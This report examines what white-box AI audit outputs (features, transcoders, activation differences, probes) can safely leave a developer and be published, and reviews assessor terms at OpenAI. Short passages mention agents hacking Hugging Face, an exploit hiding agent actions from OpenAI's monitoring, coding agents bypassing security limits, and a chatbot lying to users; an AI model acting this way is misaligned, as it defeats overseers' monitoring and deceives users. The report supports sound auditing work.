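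A coarser record might be safer. The image model's entries form 128 groups, each responding to one visual pattern across the picture. When Hoefler and colleagues revealed only how many entries survived in each group, similarity fell to 0.158, barely above the result for random positions. The equivalent for text is to report how often each feature fired in a conversation, but not on which tokens. This would probably hide the wording, but counts such as 14 for "seizures" and 9 for "unfair dismissal" would still disclose what the user talked about.

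### Example texts and labels

Example texts from private conversations are quotations, and a checker should review them as such. They can add up to a lot of text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 snippets per feature, each with ten tokens on either side of the token where the feature fired. For fifty features, that is 15,750 tokens (50 × 15 × 21). If the auditor did this with her users' conversations and no snippets overlapped, her feature list would contain about a fifth of the conversations' text.

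She can avoid most of this by running the autoencoder over public text and taking her examples from it, as Tian and colleagues did. But public text can contain personal details too. Frikha and colleagues found more than 20,000 short passages with email addresses in 1% of the Pile.

A feature that responds to something found only in the private conversations may have no public examples, but a language model could write substitutes. Tian and colleagues had a model write new texts in the style of each feature's examples. People then rated a sample of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, and judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for genuine examples. In 3.1% of comparisons, a generated text shared at least five consecutive tokens with a real example, so a checker would have to search the substitutes for copied names and phrases.

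Labels need the same check on a smaller scale. A language model often writes them from the example texts, and it might label a feature "Anna's seizures" when "seizures" would be enough. A checker can read fifty labels in a few minutes, but reading 65,536 would take weeks. An auditor who wants to export all of them would need either to search them automatically for names or to use labels written only from public examples.

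### Features tied to personal data

Some features respond to personal data in general. Frikha and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on Enron emails, then asked for people's email addresses with prompts such as "The email address of Karen Arnold is". One model, Gemma2-2b, gave the correct address for 5.15% of the 13,200 prompts. The researchers ran 1,538 passages containing email addresses through the model, ranked the autoencoder's features by how strongly they fired, and set the strongest to zero while the model wrote its replies.

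| Features set to zero | Correct addresses given | Average score on three question sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.52% |
| 100 | 3.72% | 58.54% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 58.25% |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 58.05% |

The effect came from a large group of features. Removing the strongest hundred left most of the leak, so this experiment gives no reason to think that one feature stores one person's address. A label such as "email addresses" is therefore harmless, but the example texts may contain real addresses.

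A feature's direction could be more useful to an attacker. Frikha and colleagues also shifted the feature values away from those typical of text with email addresses, and at high strength this stopped the leak entirely. Someone able to alter the model might make it leak more by shifting the values the other way.

Features can also point to trade secrets. *CircuitGuard* (2025) describes a model trained on 2,000 samples of chip-design code, 300 of them marked as proprietary. The paper's method compares how strongly each feature activates on proprietary and other code, and flags features with a large difference as critical to memorisation. An auditor who exported such a list with its example texts would show readers which features to examine for the protected code and quote some of that code.

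### A minimum count for features

A feature that fires on only one person's conversations resembles a table cell with a count of one. If its label is "complaints about a dental clinic in Leeds", a receptionist there may know who complained. A threshold rule would catch this feature, provided the checker counts people rather than conversations.

Suppose feature A fires 500 times in two conversations that one user had about a custody dispute. Feature B fires 240 times in the conversations of twelve tenants who each pasted in the same letter from their landlord.

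| What the checker counts | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which it fired | 500 | 240 |
| Conversations | 2 | 12 |
| Users | 1 | 12 |
| Original sources | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of ten, both features pass if the checker counts tokens. Feature A fails if the checker counts any other unit. Feature B also passes if the checker counts conversations or users, but its example texts would all come from one letter, and they would expose a landlord who may never have used the chatbot.

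By analogy with the rules for tables, a checker should count the people who need protection, who can include those mentioned in a conversation as well as its author. Using the smallest of the four counts is a cautious choice. As with averages, the auditor's own prompts shouldn't count, and neither should public web pages. This is a proposal, and no published rule for features defines the unit to count.

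A feature can meet the threshold and still describe one person. Suppose it fires 500 times across twelve users, with 480 firings from one user, 5 from another and 15 from the remaining ten. The 15 are less than 10% of 480, so the feature fails the *p*% rule at *p* = 10. The strongest examples probably all come from the first user, so a label written from them would describe that user's conversations. Firing counts are never negative, so a checker can apply dominance rules to them unchanged.

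A threshold tends to remove a larger share of the features in a larger dictionary, because those features are narrower, much as adding columns to a table makes its cells smaller. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that stopped firing when the examples were shortened. Together these filters removed 51% of the features in dictionaries of about 65,000 and 79% in dictionaries of a million. The auditor's users wrote far fewer tokens, so a threshold of ten users could remove even more. The auditor could use a smaller dictionary, or ask for an exception for a rare feature and export its label without examples.

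Readers also shouldn't treat a feature's count as the number of people its label applies to. Of 1,347 features that Tian and colleagues found easy to interpret, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts written to resemble the features' examples. If "seizures" fired for twelve users, others may have mentioned seizures without triggering it. These misses give users some protection against class disclosure but make the auditor's finding less reliable.

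Even if all fifty features pass, the auditor shouldn't export a table with one row per conversation. Fifty yes-or-no entries allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, so many of the 200 conversations could have a unique row. Someone who knows a few of the topics a user discussed could find that user's row and read the rest of it. Reporting only that a feature fired for 31 of 200 users avoids this because the count doesn't link one user's topics together.

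### Transcoders as partial copies

A transcoder looks much like a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates a piece of the model. Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a network called an MLP then transforms each token's vector separately. Each neuron in the MLP uses its input weights to compute a response strength, then adds its output weights, multiplied by that strength, to the MLP's output.

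Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define a transcoder *T* with input *x* as

*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*₁)

*T*(*x*) = *Dz* + *b*₂

and train it to minimise

‖MLP(*x*) − *T*(*x*)‖² + *λ* × Σ *z*ᵢ

The second term keeps most features at zero. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its own input, whereas a transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLP's output for that input. Anyone who has the rest of the model can therefore replace the MLP with the transcoder. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports doing this with all 32 MLPs of an image generator. The new images kept the composition, objects and style of the originals and differed mainly in fine detail.

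Researchers can also use a transcoder's weights to learn how the model works, without running it on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one feature's input weights by the vectors in the model's lookup table to see which tokens would make the feature fire. The top results were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature apparently responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones. In the same way, they calculated how strongly a feature in one layer drives a feature in a later one.

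*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that transcoders copy weights. It compares the weights of transcoder features with those of the model's neurons, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 78% of the neurons matched a transcoder feature with a similarity of at least 0.7 when the transcoder had about 32,000 features. The share was 93% with about 256,000 features, and larger transcoders didn't raise it further.

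A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so a matching feature is a rough copy of a neuron. Matches were rare in early layers, and most transcoder features don't match any neuron. But matching features fire often enough that they accounted for more than half of all firings in late layers.

A thief without the model's real weights wouldn't know which transcoder features match neurons. Two transcoders for the same layer could help the thief find them, because features that match neurons tend to reappear when training starts from different random weights. Among the smallest transcoders Shabalin and Piotrowski compared, about 9,800 features reappeared in a second run, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. If a custodian releases two transcoders, the thief can keep the features they share and discard most of the rest.

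An autoencoder seems to copy less than a transcoder. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two on a model built so that the true neuron vectors are known. The transcoder's output vectors were about 53% more similar to the true vectors than the autoencoder's.

A custodian that protects its model's weights should therefore treat a transcoder as part of the model. A transcoder with 32,768 features and a width of 4,096 has about 268 million weights, more than the roughly 200 million in an entire layer, including the MLP, of a 7-billion-parameter model. It can't replace a chatbot by itself, because it lacks the attention weights and the other layers, but it might help someone train a copy. The auditor can still export labels and user counts for a transcoder's features, because these contain none of its weights.

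### What a comparison of two models reveals

Auditors may also compare a model before and after extra training, known as fine-tuning, to see what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that such a comparison can reveal the subject of the training. They ran both versions of a model on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they averaged the difference between the two activations at the middle layer:

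*δ*ⱼ = average of (*a*ⱼ after fine-tuning − *a*ⱼ before)

To decode the averages, they inserted each one into a short prompt to see which words the model associated with it, and they also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions. One test used a model that other researchers had given a preference for cats by training it only on sequences of numbers. The decoded words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when the model was asked for a joke about a barista with the average added, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

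Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

| What the agent had | Broad purpose identified | Specific details identified |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Decoded differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
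| 50 questions and no differences | 39% | 1% |

At a width of 4,096, the five averages contain 20,480 numbers, or about 41 kilobytes. Each one covers 10,000 public passages, so it easily passes a threshold rule. But the averages reveal the developer's training data, which needs protection because it might concern an unreleased product or a client's confidential records. Adding more public passages wouldn't hide it.

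A reader needs a model to decode the averages, though not necessarily the fine-tuned one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) includes a method that decodes them with a tool fitted to the original model. If a developer built its chatbot from a public model, anyone could try this. Even if the auditor exports no differences, a reader can compute them from average activations released for one version in March and for the next in June, provided both releases used the same passages.

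Ordinary training may leave much weaker traces. Minder and colleagues attribute the effect to overfitting, because every training example in these models concerned the same subject. Fine-tuning a model to chat left little or no trace, and training on a somewhat broader field left a partial trace. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent's average grade never exceeded the grade for identifying the broad purpose.

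Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this more widely in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to give models of about 1 billion parameters one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched how often each version showed its quirk, so that no version's quirk would be easier to find just because it was stronger. Versions that learned the quirk during the model's original training on preferred replies were usually among the hardest to interpret. One decoding method identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's replies.

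However, Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably hide a quirk. It made the quirk harder to detect in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. A custodian therefore can't assume that a comparison is safe just because the training data was varied. The risk is greatest for a model fine-tuned on one narrow subject, such as a single client's documents.

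A checker could decode the differences before deciding on release. *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses a version of this test to judge whether an experimental model is realistic. It decodes 20 words for each of the first five positions and measures what share relates to the fine-tuning. A high share would be a good reason to withhold the averages, but a low share is weaker evidence that release is safe, because another decoding method might find more.

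Decoding can also suggest the wrong subject. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions of one model's differences mentioned "book" in 40% of cases where the fine-tuning concerned a different word. A checker who knows the real subject can recognise such errors, but an outside reader might publish a false claim about what the developer trained on.

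## How current audits decide what may be published

Two decisions determine whether an audit output is published. The custodian first decides whether it may leave the controlled environment, and then somebody decides whether it may appear in a published report. Health-data services largely merge these decisions because their checkers assume that any file that leaves could become public. AI developers have begun to separate them, and when deciding what to publish, they mostly consider whether information is confidential rather than what a reader could infer from it.

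METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, went through both gates when they reviewed the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. Each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received their full 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Keeping the devices on site stopped files from leaving, but the researchers still left with what they had learned, which only the second gate could control.

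### The terms for OpenAI's four assessors

The protocols OpenAI published on 16 November 2026 cover both gates. They have sections on a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, conversations with employees, cooling-off periods, and the periods for publication and responsible disclosure (telling a company about a security flaw and allowing time for a fix before publishing). The conditions differ between assessors.

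Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They will publish two reports. Under the terms that thezvi reproduces, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

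OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo itself. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists technical infeasibility, security risks and intellectual property as the permitted grounds. Here too, OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it looks bad.

A separate condition covers what Apollo learns from talking with OpenAI employees. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. The condition is sensible because an engineer may misremember or know only some of the facts, but it also gives OpenAI some control over leads that came from its own staff. An assessor who hears that the company fine-tuned a model on a particular subject might be able to confirm this by comparing activations,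 as Minder and colleagues did with the cat-loving model. Even then, OpenAI could ask her to redact the result as confidential.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about redactions. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined, and can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

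METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model receives rewards for its actions). It can sample saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and it sets its own priorities within what OpenAI calls agreed access and safety arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that OpenAI left those arrangements undefined, and objects to the company setting different terms for each assessor. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

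Apollo and OpenAI have since disagreed about how much the pilot covers. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research said in early December that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

These terms describe in some detail what assessors may see, including source code, raw reasoning and individual training checkpoints. But the reported terms don't specify whether an assessor may export or publish any particular type of internal output, such as activations, attribution maps, probe weights or features.

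### Goodfire

This matters most for Goodfire, because its job is to analyse model internals. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the work as "model forensics". Goodfire's researchers will use their own interpretability platform to watch internal signals during training and look for problems that ordinary monitoring misses. They will probably produce much the same outputs as the auditor in the invented case, but far more of them.

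Most of these outputs may never need to leave OpenAI, because its researchers are the main audience. If Goodfire finds a feature that fires when the model cheats on a test, it can share the feature's direction, firing record and example texts with them internally. Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns, but the reported terms don't include a criterion for choosing what to publish.

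The effect of the first gate depends on where the platform runs. If it runs entirely on OpenAI's machines, nothing leaves until Goodfire asks for it. If any part runs on Goodfire's servers, activations could leave continuously, long before anyone drafts a report. OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, which suggests that the platform runs entirely on OpenAI's machines.

OpenAI has more reason to worry about trade secrets with Goodfire than with the other assessors. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. IT之家 relays that the two didn't reach a deal, and that Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, invested $1 million in Goodfire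 in 2025. A probe trained on one model is usually useless on another, but knowing which training stage produced a behaviour could be valuable to any competitor.

The same facts give outsiders reason to doubt Goodfire's independence. A company that hopes to sell its tools to OpenAI has little incentive to contest a redaction, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

### The dispute over publication rights

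In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". In October, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that both companies had been seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have shifted by 8 October.

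Both companies disputed at least part of this. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

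OpenAI's description doesn't match the review of its monitoring system. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose redactions in that review, although they could in some earlier evaluations. They expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

Anthropic distinguishes between evaluators, not between outputs. In terms of the Five Safes, it relaxes the check on outputs once it trusts the people. This is a reasonable guard against dishonest evaluators, but it does nothing to prevent accidental leaks, because a table that isolates one user's conversation discloses just as much when an experienced evaluator publishes it.

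According to Reuters' sources, the companies mainly fear that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. These measures address what evaluators know, which output checkers cannot inspect.

Security is a stronger argument for withholding, at least for a while. METR and Redwood found an exploit that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions out of OpenAI's monitoring, and a possible way for its coding agents to bypass security limits. Publishing the details immediately might have helped someone use them. OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the reviewers haven't verified this. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports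 that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before publication. A delay suits security flaws because the danger shrinks once the company has fixed them. A training method, however, may stay valuable for years, and a company that treats both as "confidential" may permanently redact details of a flaw that needed only a three-month delay.

Evaluators worry that the evidence they need is often what companies want to keep secret. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. For example, one claim Apollo has to assess is that training gave the model no incentive to subvert oversight. The evidence for or against this is in training data, rewards and records of interventions, which are also what a competitor would most like to see. If OpenAI redacts them, Apollo can still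 publish its conclusion, but readers can't check it against the evidence.

According to thezvi, three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI go further and argue that the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They are in a dispute with the company. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter to ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

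### METR's account of its own redactions

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the best description of how such negotiations work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR prepared a private report for each company, each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft one week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

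METR opens by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. This tells readers more than silence would, but METR calls the judgement subjective. It also acknowledges that companies removed, without any note in the text, "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims. One such detail may not matter to a conclusion, but readers might have wanted several of them when deciding how far to believe it.

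Other pressures affected the report before redaction. Each company could withdraw silently until it had approved its information for release. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions because it depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions and describes the arrangement as an improvement on earlier ones, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

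The same thing happened when METR and Redwood investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing the company's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was left out. But they also said that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly out of fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Health researchers whose tables fail a disclosure check don't usually have to wonder whether objecting will lose them access to the next dataset.

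### What access proposals and the EU Code leave open

Charnock and colleagues think white-box access is manageable, partly because of safeguards that other industries already use. The monitoring review gives their view some support, since two outsiders worked on site with internal code and documents. But it was a small trial, and it examined a monitoring system, not activations or weights. Secure premises also can't make an export safe once the custodian has released it.

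The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code from July 2025, calls for appropriate access for external evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what that means in practice. Developers that sign the Code commit to publishing summaries of their safety reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material to protect sensitive commercial information or to keep safeguards effective. Both reasons are legitimate, but the Code provides no tests for applying them to particular kinds of output.

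### Rule, principle or discretion

The terms vary in how tightly they bind the developer at the second gate:

| Review | What the developer can keep out of the public report | Can the reviewers reveal that something is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report on four companies | Any non-public information about itself | Yes, though METR did so only for removals it considered highly relevant |
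| METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive information within it | Not independently |
| Apollo's assessment | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Yes |
| Transluce's assessment | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Yes, if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
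| Goodfire's assessment | No criterion reported | Not reported |

Only Transluce's ban on results about internal-only models is a definite rule, because any two people who applied it would reach the same answer. It is also very crude, because if the model was unreleased, the auditor couldn't publish the finding that it had lied, or even a harmless count such as her lie detector's 276 correct answers out of 300.

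Apollo's terms are closer to a principle because they exclude one bad reason for a redaction, much as principles-based checkers must consider only disclosure risk. But they don't require OpenAI to show that a reader could learn something harmful. "Non-public information" is an even weaker criterion, because everything an embedded assessor finds is non-public until she publishes it.

In most of these arrangements, then, the developer has some discretion over what counts as "confidential", and procedures limit that discretion to varying degrees. These procedures are useful because an appeal to a board committee may discourage a company from removing an embarrassing paragraph, and a published complaint about redactions could damage its reputation. Readers can learn from them that something is missing, but not whether it needed protection.

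If each type of output had its own test, the developer would have to name the harm that publishing it could cause. Suppose an auditor finds that a chatbot lied in 4% of test conversations before fine-tuning and 9% afterwards, and wants to publish these figures with the average change in the chatbot's activations. The developer might object that anyone could decode the averages and learn which client's documents it had used. That would justify withholding the averages but not the percentages. If the report also quoted a user's conversation, the developer would need a different reason for removing the quotation, and the auditor could offer a count of users instead.

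Such tests would also let her plan. If she knew that the custodian required ten users behind every feature and wouldn't release example texts from private logs, she could collect public examples from the first day. The redaction notice could also give readers something to assess, such as "the developer removed three activation averages because they reveal a client's data" rather than "the developer removed confidential information."

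Tests of this kind would not settle every dispute. A sentence such as "the model began to lie after the developer rewarded short answers" contains no vectors or user data for the tests to check, but it may be both a trade secret and the most important finding in the report. Someone has to weigh the developer's interest in secrecy against the public's interest in knowing, and under the current terms a person who works for the developer does this first.

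## Checking a whole set of exports

Suppose an auditor has spent two months testing whether a closed chatbot lies to its users. The model's activations have 8,192 entries. She used 2,000 conversations with an average of 500 tokens each: 1,700 that she wrote and 300 from the logs of 300 different users. For her lie detector, a probe, she averaged one layer's activations over each conversation. She trained it on four fifths of the conversations and tested it on the rest, rotating until she had tested every conversation, then trained a final version on all 2,000. She now asks to take home:

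- a table showing how often the detector was right, in which one cell is 4
- the detector's weights
- every activation at that layer, a million vectors or about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number
- 50 labelled features with example texts
- 12 attribution maps, eight of her own conversations and four of users' conversations

The case and its results are invented, but a custodian could work through a real request in the same way.

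### Sorting the request

The checker should start by asking whether the auditor needs the whole set of exports. HBS (2026), which runs a secure environment for health data in Northern Ireland, tells researchers to request only the results they need. It also investigates hidden data, such as hidden tabs, text in the same colour as the background, or values at the far edge of a worksheet, as a possible breach. The auditor could hide a gigabyte in the activation file by changing only the last bit of each number, and nobody would notice by looking. The checker should also check the file format of the attribution maps because, as Ritchie points out, an SVG image contains the exact values behind the picture.

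Existing software can test only part of the request. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes a free program that runs standard tests while researchers work. By default it requires ten contributors per cell and ten residual degrees of freedom, and it applies both dominance rules. The accuracy table would fail because of the cell of 4. The detector would also fail because it has 2,000 − 8,193 = −6,193 residual degrees of freedom. The program has no test for the other three exports, so it would refer them to a human checker. It also refers any output that contains negative values, because its tests aren't well defined for such values.

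The four proposed classes below are based on an analogy with safe and unsafe statistics, and nobody has tried them in practice. An export that belongs to several classes has to meet the conditions of each.

| Class | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Accuracy tables, number of users per feature | Release if they pass the rules for tables |
| Text | Example texts, maps with words, activations of single tokens | Withhold unless the conversation itself could leave |
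| Fitted to records | Probes, steering vectors, dictionaries trained on users' conversations | Withhold until the auditor refits them without users, or simulated attacks find no leak |
| Parts of the model | Activations, score vectors, gradients, probes | Release only within a running limit |

The simulated attacks would be like those of Smith and colleagues, with the same weakness that a failed attack doesn't prove safety.

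### Five decisions

| Export | What needs protection | Class | Main test | Decision | Least damaging alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy table | The four users | Counts | Ten users per cell | Release as an exception | Merge the cell with another |
| Detector | Users in its training data, the model's width | Fitted to records, part of the model | Degrees of freedom, users' shares | Refuse | A smaller detector trained without users |
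| Activations | Users' text, hidden instructions, weights | Text, part of the model | Could the conversations leave? How many vectors? | Refuse | Shortened averages of her own conversations |
| Features | Users and people they mention | Counts, text | Ten users, dominance, a reading of the labels | Release 38 labels with counts | Examples from public text |
| Maps | Four users' words | Text | Whose words are they? | Release eight | Maps of similar conversations that she writes |

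The accuracy table is the easiest to judge:

| | Lies caught | Lies missed | Honest replies passed | Honest replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her conversations | 790 | 60 | 810 | 40 |
| Users' conversations | 31 | 4 | 252 | 13 |

Preen and colleagues say that a researcher who wants an exception has to show that the output reveals nothing sensitive, that it matters, and that the case is unusual. The auditor has good grounds for requesting one. The table has no topics, dates or places, so even someone who knows that a friend's conversation was in the audit can't tell which cell the conversation is in. And the four missed lies are part of her only evidence about lies to real users. If the checker still refuses, she could merge them with the 13 false alarms and report 17 errors, but readers would no longer know how many lies the detector missed. Publishing a detection rate of 89% instead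 wouldn't hide the 4 from anyone who knows that there were 35 lies.

The detector is harder to approve because 300 of its training conversations came from users and it has far more weights than training examples. The proposed alternative uses a step from Goyal and colleagues, who averaged a model's activations over each reply and used a random matrix to reduce each average to 256 numbers. They did this to keep their probes small, but it could also protect the model. If the auditor does the same and trains only on her own 1,700 conversations, the detector has 257 coefficients and 1,443 degrees of freedom. None of its training data comes from users, and it doesn't reveal the model's width as long as the random matrix isn't exported.

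Of the million activation vectors, 150,000 come from users' conversations and need the same protection as the text. The other 850,000 expose no user directly, but they could help a reader decode other activations or solve for weights. A ceiling of one tenth of the model's width would allow 819 vectors. That may be too strict for activations from only one layer, but the auditor probably needs far fewer than 850,000. Reducing each of her own conversations to 256 numbers would produce a 0.87-megabyte file, about 19,000 times smaller than the one she requested. The custodian could keep the full file so that a later auditor can repeat the analysis on site.

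Suppose 41 of the 50 features fire for at least ten users, but one user accounts for nearly all the firings of three of those 41. The other 38 can leave with their labels and user counts once the checker has looked for names in the labels. The auditor can request exceptions for the remaining 12. All the example texts from users' conversations stay inside.

She can export the eight maps of her own conversations if she crops out any hidden instructions. She wants the other four because they show the four lies that the detector missed. She could instead write conversations that fool the detector in the same way and map those.

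### What the exports reveal together

The accuracy table is a safe exception only if nothing else describes the four users. If their attribution maps were also released, readers would see the conversations behind the table's four-user cell. A breakdown of the features by outcome could similarly show that one of the four had asked about a custody dispute. The checker therefore can't make a final decision on the table before deciding on the maps and features.

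The original detector and the activation file are also riskier together. A reader with both can average each conversation's activations, apply the detector and see whether it flagged the conversation as a lie. Because the detector has too few degrees of freedom, the reader may also recover the auditor's own labels, "lie" or "honest", just as a reader could recover the salaries from the two-person wage regression.

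Removing the users' activations from the file would not fully solve this. A reader with the auditor's 1,700 averages could remove everything those averages might have contributed to the detector's weights, and the remainder would have to come from the 300 users. This is a reason to refit the detector without the users even if their activations are never exported.

Differencing can also connect an average to the accuracy table. Suppose the custodian lets the auditor export the average activation of the 35 user conversations that contain lies, and later the average of the 31 in which the detector caught them. Both averages cover more than ten users, but

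(35 × *m*₃₅ − 31 × *m*₃₁) / 4

is the average of the four missed lies. The custodian wouldn't have released that average if she had asked for it directly.

A checker has to look for such combinations by hand. Preen and colleagues explain that their program doesn't yet compare outputs, partly because custodians' rules for doing so are often unclear. The program also tests each output as the researcher creates it, whereas a later comparison would require her to find the other outputs and supply much more information. Five exports form ten pairs, but adding twenty earlier exports makes 300, and some leaks appear only when three or more exports are combined.

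Revisions add to the problem because the refitted detector needs a new accuracy table, and comparing it with the old one could show that the result changed for a single user. The custodian should therefore release an accuracy table only once the detector is final. Ritchie describes a facility that gave a researcher "two chances" to get a large set of tables right and would release nothing after that. An audit could use a similar limit.

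### A tally across auditors and time

Ritchie advises checkers they generally don't need to look at earlier releases unless they suspect several near-identical outputs. Researchers define their groups in different ways, so subtracting one project's table from another's rarely reveals data about any one person. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model's weights, because different prompts give an attacker more independent equations about the same weights.

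Imagine that each auditor may export 800 pairs of vectors, one from each side of the same matrix. Ten auditors who use different prompts could export 8,000 pairs, and the eleventh would take the total past 8,192, which is enough to calculate the matrix. If they had all used the same prompts, they would still have only 800 pairs between them. In general, if auditor *i* has *r*ᵢ independent vectors from one point in the model, the number they have together lies between

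max *r*ᵢ and Σ *r*ᵢ

The custodian can calculate the exact number because it has every export.

*DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) gives the same kind of bounds for differential privacy. If several analysts pool their results, the total privacy loss is at least the largest individual loss and at most the sum. The system keeps a table with a row for each analyst and a column for each view of the data, and refuses any query that would exceed the limit for a row, a column or the whole table. To keep the total near the lower bound, it creates one noisy answer and gives less trusted analysts the same answer with more noise, so pooling these answers reveals no more than the original noisy answer.

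A developer could apply this idea by using the same random matrix for every auditor. If 32 auditors ran the same prompts but each received 256 numbers per prompt from a different matrix, together they would have 8,192 numbers per prompt, as many as in the full activation. With a shared matrix, they would all have the same 256 numbers.

A shared limit also has to be divided among analysts. Zhang and He point out that an outside analyst who asks first can use it up before more trusted colleagues ask anything, so their system gives more trusted analysts a larger share. An AI developer that decided whom to trust could give a critical auditor very little. It would be fairer to fix the shares before any audit begins, or to let someone outside the company set them.

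Instead of counting vectors, a custodian could estimate how much the recipients have learned. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, designed a monitor that does this for decision trees that customers query online. It trains its own copy on each customer's questions and answers, then measures how much uncertainty about a set of test cases the copy removes:

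extraction status = 100 × (information gain of the copy) / (information gain of the original)

If the original tree removes 0.8 bits of uncertainty and the copy removes 0.4, the customer has extracted 50% of the model by this measure. The owner sets the level that triggers a warning. To detect customers who may be working together, the monitor starts with the customer who has learned most, then repeatedly adds whoever would increase the group's knowledge most.

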